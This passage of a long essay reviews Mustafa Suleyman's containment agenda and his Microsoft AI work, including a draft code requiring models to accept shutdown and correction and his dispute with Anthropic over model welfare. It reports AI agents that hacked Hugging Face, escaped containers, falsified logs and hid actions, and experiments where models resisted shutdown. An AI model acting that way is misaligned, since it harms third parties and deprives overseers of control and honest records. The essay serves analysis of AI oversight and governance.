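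The model also shows that two of Suleyman's steps conflict. He wants the industry to share its failures openly, but if the public knows which sellers screen badly, so does an attacker. The guide therefore recommends keeping some uncertainty about which sellers screen, which a published list of approved suppliers would reduce. The tenth step, coherence, means resolving trade-offs like this one, but the book offers little help with that.

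Outside the US, the seventh step has produced parallel efforts more than a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes initiatives in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that the wish to sell to the American market could spread screening abroad without a diplomatic agreement. At least one German supplier has already adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

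By late 2026, governments and companies had made real attempts at the steps on technical safety, choke points and government in this field, and partial ones at those on audits and alliances. There is little sign of the public movement that the ninth step calls for, apart from a letter from chief executives and professors, which may not count. Realistic test purchases before and after the US policy takes full effect would show whether the layers work together. Even a good result would only partly apply to AI. As with synthetic DNA, a few companies make advanced chips and governments can control their sale. But once someone has released a trained model, others can copy it at almost no cost, without going through a seller who could check the order.

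### Who would gain from containment

Licences, audits and choke points all give power to whoever runs them. The sixth step could also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and inspections more easily than startups or university groups. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, as a risk even in DNA screening. Giansiracusa made a related complaint about the book's case for limiting the distribution of AI systems, since many experts think open release is the best way to find and fix faults in these systems.

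Suleyman can reply that an all-seeing state is one of the two outcomes he wants to avoid, and that leaving AI alone would also concentrate power. The book predicts that a few very large companies will gain the most from AI. DNA screening supports him on one point, because it puts the burden on some 200 sellers and their customers and doesn't require watching the whole population. But he gives no clear test for when containment has gone too far, so a government could extend its controls from chips to everyone's computers and claim at each stage to be following his advice.

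Suleyman also profits from the technology he warns about. Inflection had announced its largest funding round a little over two months before publication, and a book that calls AI the most important transformation of our lifetimes is good publicity for an AI company. His fourth step adds to the conflict of interest, because if critics must become builders to be credible, as he argues, many of them will end up with a financial interest in the thing they criticise. McCluskey thought that this advice depended on controversial assumptions that the book does not defend. Giansiracusa noted that Suleyman dwelt on his own efforts to raise the alarm but left out others who had done so for years, including all the women in a recent Rolling Stone article on the subject.

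Suleyman admits in the book that he is biased about whether AI matters. Some of his proposals would cost companies like his a lot of money, particularly the tax on automation and the compulsory spending on safety. Giansiracusa credited him with going further than most of the industry on the dangers of the profit motive. Self-interest doesn't refute Suleyman's argument, but it is a reason to give more weight to reviewers with nothing at stake. Gates, who called the book his favourite on AI, had invested in Inflection and co-founded Microsoft, which employed Suleyman by the time Gates wrote his review.

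### AI that escapes control

The book's most serious gap is its treatment of AI that acts against its makers' wishes. It deals mostly with what people might do with AI. McCluskey found only one sentence advising developers to avoid autonomy and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities. He could not tell whether Suleyman thought these rules more important than a ban on using AI for electioneering. He also asked how limits on copying a model could work if the model might copy itself.

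In September 2023, Suleyman told MIT Technology Review that talk of existential risk had been a "completely bonkers distraction" from about 101 more practical issues, such as privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’* (Confino, 2023) reported the remark along with his claim that governments were "totally going to be able to regulate" AI, using methods that had worked before. Suleyman also proposed limits on recursive self-improvement and suggested that it might need a licence, as handling anthrax or nuclear material does.

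In context, he was not dismissing every extreme danger. The forum thread *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI?* (2023) records that he had signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. But his confidence about regulation is hard to reconcile with his book, which had just described regulation as the easy answer people give to avoid thinking about the problem. His company, Inflection, did not make up for what the book left out. According to the thread, it did not really engage with misalignment, the problem of AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and seemed to have no plan for it.

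Suleyman's best defence is about timing. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that AI pursuing its own agenda would not be a problem for the next few years, but would become an entirely legitimate concern in perhaps eight to twelve, and that people should plan for it. In *The Coming Wave*, though, he expects AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years. By these forecasts, such systems would exist for about five years before controlling them became a pressing worry, and he did not explain why it would take so long.

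## Microsoft AI: building superintelligence while arguing for limits

Six months after the book came out, Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, including the Copilot assistant, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser. He could not yet build the kind of system the book warned about. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, its main supplier of models, barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of any model it trained by limiting the computing power it could use. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

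In autumn 2025, a new agreement with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue AGI. On November 6, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, and said Microsoft would continue to work closely with OpenAI. In March 2026, Microsoft handed Copilot, his best-known product, to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive. Suleyman turned to building models, the part of his work that bears most directly on containment.

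On June 2, 2026 he launched seven models that Microsoft had built itself. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, is a medium-sized reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Microsoft ranked it only among the strongest models of its size overall, but said that it matched leading models on key software engineering tests and that people in blind comparisons preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from the AI company Anthropic. Microsoft described a smaller programming model as comparable to Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line, and called its transcription model the best in the world.

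In December 2026, Suleyman said that Microsoft was, by his own estimate, two or perhaps three months behind the frontier, and that this was deliberate because being at the very front costs so much (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). It is hard to believe that the gap was entirely deliberate. A year earlier, he had told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a team focused on "developing the absolute frontier" and that getting there would take several years. Microsoft also could not train very large models until late 2025, so it would have been behind in any case.

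### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman describes AGI as AI that matches people at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond them, probably because it keeps getting better at learning. He wants to build humanist superintelligence, his term for very capable AI kept within set limits and under human control. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) starts from the difficulty of controlling superintelligence without such limits. People would have to contain a constantly self-improving system for as long as it existed, and every laboratory and government would have to succeed. He writes that he has met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with a reassuring answer to how people could do this.

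If Suleyman is right, it makes sense to build more limited AI. A hospital needs a system that is excellent at diagnosis, but that system does not need to be able to design its own successor. He proposes systems aimed at particular problems, with real restrictions on their autonomy, and hopes they would bring almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks. His three examples are medicine, clean energy and a personal AI companion for everyone who wants one.

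This means giving up some generality and independence, and probably some speed. He concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, so a careful company could lose to a careless one unless companies and governments coordinate.

The weak point is the idea of a superintelligence confined to one field. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for diagnosing patients. He reported that it solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors could not use outside resources, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. The larger problem is that MAI-DxO guides general-purpose language models through the steps of a diagnosis, and its best early results came from an OpenAI model. Only the outer layer is medical, and the model underneath keeps its other abilities. The companion is not confined to one field either, since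 Suleyman wants it to help people learn, work and cope with daily life.

Microsoft has named some conditions under which it would stop developing an AI system. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, the company would pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. The framework covers AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, as well as advanced autonomy. In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape human control. In both cases, Microsoft decides whether the conditions for stopping have been met.

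### The code of conduct

On September 14, 2026 Suleyman's division published a draft of more detailed rules, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Suleyman described it to a news agency as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, in Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, gives the fullest summary of the rules:

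- Models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, make malicious deepfakes or deceive the people overseeing them. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can switch these red lines off.
- Models must never resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people.
- They must make their reasoning visible and must not hide their actions.
- They must stay within the task they have received and not expand its goals.
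- Any other AI system to which they pass work must follow rules at least as strict and must also obey an instruction to shut down.

The code ranks above users' wishes, and models are supposed to resist any attempt to change it through a web page or document. They must also count every violation as a failure, Reuters reported. This rule addresses the known problem that an AI system rewarded for finishing a task may break rules to finish it. The draft states that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood, welfare and rights for models.

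Suleyman told the agency that a recent incident had made safety urgent. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done. He called it "a warning shot". In 2023, three years before the incident, he had expected AI that pursues its own agenda to become a serious concern in eight to twelve years.

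Microsoft asked for public comments on the draft over six weeks, ending in late October. It left some questions open, such as how a model should treat a person in a sensitive state. It plans to revise the draft and use it to guide training from 2027, so the models it launched in June 2026 predate the rules.

Training on such a document makes good behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it. For example, despite the rule about visible reasoning, a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually led to its answer. With Microsoft's Frontier Tuning service, customers can train MAI models further on their own data, and developers can adjust the models' weights. Later training can weaken earlier safety training, even when nobody intends it. To keep the promise that no customer can override the red lines, Microsoft would have to test the tuned models as well as its own.

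### The dispute over consciousness

The draft's position on consciousness follows from an argument Suleyman had been making for a year. His August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, was about seemingly conscious AI, meaning AI that shows the outward signs of consciousness, whether or not it has any experience. He thought developers could build it within two or three years by combining fluent language, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims to have feelings. He saw no evidence that any system was conscious, but he feared that many people would believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights. He returned to these risks in a 2026 paper.

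Two days after publishing the draft code, Suleyman criticised Anthropic by name in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). It raises three objections to *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model, Claude, and wrote with Claude as the main reader.

Suleyman's first argument is that Anthropic's approach is circular. The company trains Claude on a text that calls its moral status uncertain, Claude then expresses that uncertainty, and people take this as a sign of an inner self. His second argument is that the text encourages human traits in Claude, such as curiosity about its own existence and a clear sense of its values. He also objects to Anthropic's invitation to Claude to act as a "conscientious objector", which he calls a loaded historical and legal term (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). His third argument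 is that consciousness is probably biological. On this view, feelings evolved to help living bodies stay alive, and a language model has no body to keep stable.

He worries more about control. The Hugging Face agents, which he numbers at about 1,200, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out of their containers and falsified their logs. He asks readers to imagine that the same agents had also believed people were violating their rights.

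Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally, and does not claim that Claude is conscious, but it considers the question of moral patienthood "live enough to warrant caution". There is a good case for caution, because no one has an accepted test for consciousness in machines, companies run these systems in enormous numbers, and some precautions are easy to take. One lets certain Claude models end a conversation. Suleyman described this feature as a way out for a model that feels offended or upset. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic describes it more narrowly, as a feature for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse, built mainly as part of exploratory work on AI welfare.

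Anthropic also answers part of the first objection in the constitution. It acknowledges that Claude's statements about its consciousness have roots in its training data, including the constitution itself, and says that it therefore does not treat them as evidence. The company has not always seemed so careful in practice. In February 2026 it held a "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3, to learn its preferences, then gave it a blog because it had asked to keep sharing its reflections. But if Microsoft trains its models on a code that describes them as not conscious, their denials will not be evidence either.

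Microsoft and Anthropic are closer on shutdown than the argument suggests. Anthropic lets Claude refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but asks it not to use deception or sabotage to resist shutdown or retraining. The remaining question is a factual one, whether telling a model that it might have interests makes it harder to control. The Hugging Face incident can't answer it, because the agents came from OpenAI, which does not train its models on Anthropic's constitution. If anything, the incident shows that agents can deceive and escape without that training. Suleyman also cites experiments in which models interfered with attempts to shut them down, but *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, points out that the experiments do not show that welfare training was the cause. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one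 with the constitution's passages about moral status and one without, and compare how often each hides its actions, seeks resources or resists shutdown.

Suleyman's view of the biology has shifted between interviews and essays. On November 1, 2026, he published another essay, *Don't build conscious superintelligence*. According to 虎嗅, he wrote that he had never meant AI could not become conscious, only that today's systems are not. He added that new data would change his mind. If signs of consciousness appeared during training, he wanted everyone to pause until researchers could remove them by design. He also wanted developers to publish any such evidence at once.

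Five weeks later he told Fortune that consciousness means the capacity to suffer, and that suffering needs a "biologically instantiated pain network". When the interviewer mentioned research that had found patterns inside models that work somewhat like pain, Suleyman dismissed it because the patterns have no counterpart in biology. By that definition no computer could ever count as conscious, so the condition for his pause could never be met. The pause would become a real commitment only if he said what evidence from a machine he would accept.

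Microsoft also has money at stake. It sells AI as a tool, and customers could not freely copy, retrain or delete a tool that had rights. Microsoft also invests in Anthropic and buys its models, but Constantin recalls that Suleyman said in June 2026 that Microsoft wanted to "eliminate" what it pays for them. These interests do not make him wrong, but they are a good reason to want independent research on the question. Anthropic has interests of its own, since a chatbot that might have an inner life attracts attention. Suleyman himself once promoted Pi for its emotional intelligence.

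### Influence from inside the company

In interviews with Mallaby in 2024 and 2025, both Hassabis and Suleyman said the governance talks had been futile. Their experience supports the view that safety depends on influential people inside the companies that build AI. An owner that funds a laboratory is unlikely to give outsiders final authority over it, but may listen to the person who runs it. The book advises critics to become builders for the same reason. At Microsoft, Suleyman can do more than write another warning, because he has a research team, a large computing cluster and a chance to decide how the company's models behave.

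But the failure of the talks is also a reason not to rely on insiders. DeepMind's founders had plenty of influence, but it failed when it conflicted with the owner's interests. Suleyman's position at Microsoft similarly depends on Nadella, as the loss of Copilot showed. Microsoft can rewrite its code of conduct whenever it likes, and no outsider can enforce it.

Another objection is that Microsoft's laboratory adds a competitor to a race that the book describes as a main obstacle to containment. Suleyman rejects talk of a race, but in November 2025 he told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, was "totally right" that America should accelerate. He added that developers should go as fast as they could without causing harm. Microsoft would reduce the pressure only slightly by staying a few months behind, because a well-funded company that close gives the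 leading developers a reason to hurry.

By September 2026 Suleyman's emphasis had moved to coordination. "Now's the time," he told Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief*, explaining that coordination means telling responsible third parties how capable one's models are. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Nadella also welcomed what he called "deliberate pacing". But Suleyman declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10%. Suleyman said this was "not really a helpful frame", although he had signed the 2023 statement on that risk.

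Outside testing is the best available measure of how far a company accepts limits. Two days before the interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Suleyman answered that laboratories had discussed such arrangements for years and still had several problems to solve, including how to find a neutral party and define the evaluators' role. His rivals soon solved some of these problems. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from the evaluation group METR and had no right to veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Both companies kept some power to redact. A similar agreement at Microsoft would do more for containment than the code, because people Suleyman does not manage could check whether the models follow it.

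Microsoft's other commitments are looser. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes an internal standard that now separates the duties of those who develop a model from those who deploy it, which should make it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong. On November 9, 2026, Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, France, Canada and others. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call is a small step towards the alliances in the book's plan, but it would not have stopped any company from releasing a model.

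Microsoft's release decisions are better evidence of its commitment to limits than its declarations. In June 2026, it launched its models on several outside platforms as well as its own, which points towards wide distribution. That may be reasonable for models behind the frontier, which add little to what people can already get elsewhere. The commitment will be harder to keep if Microsoft catches up and one of its models fails a safety check shortly before a launch.

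By Suleyman's forecasts, that could happen soon. In February 2026 he said that AI would fully automate most computer-based tasks within 12 to 18 months. In December he was a little more cautious, expecting models to outperform people on "many, if not most" digital office tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. He said that training runs with 1,000 times today's computing power were on the way, and that safety, alignment and containment were now "the only thing that matters". Microsoft will not start training models under its code until 2027, so on this timetable it will have at most a year or two to find out whether the rules work.
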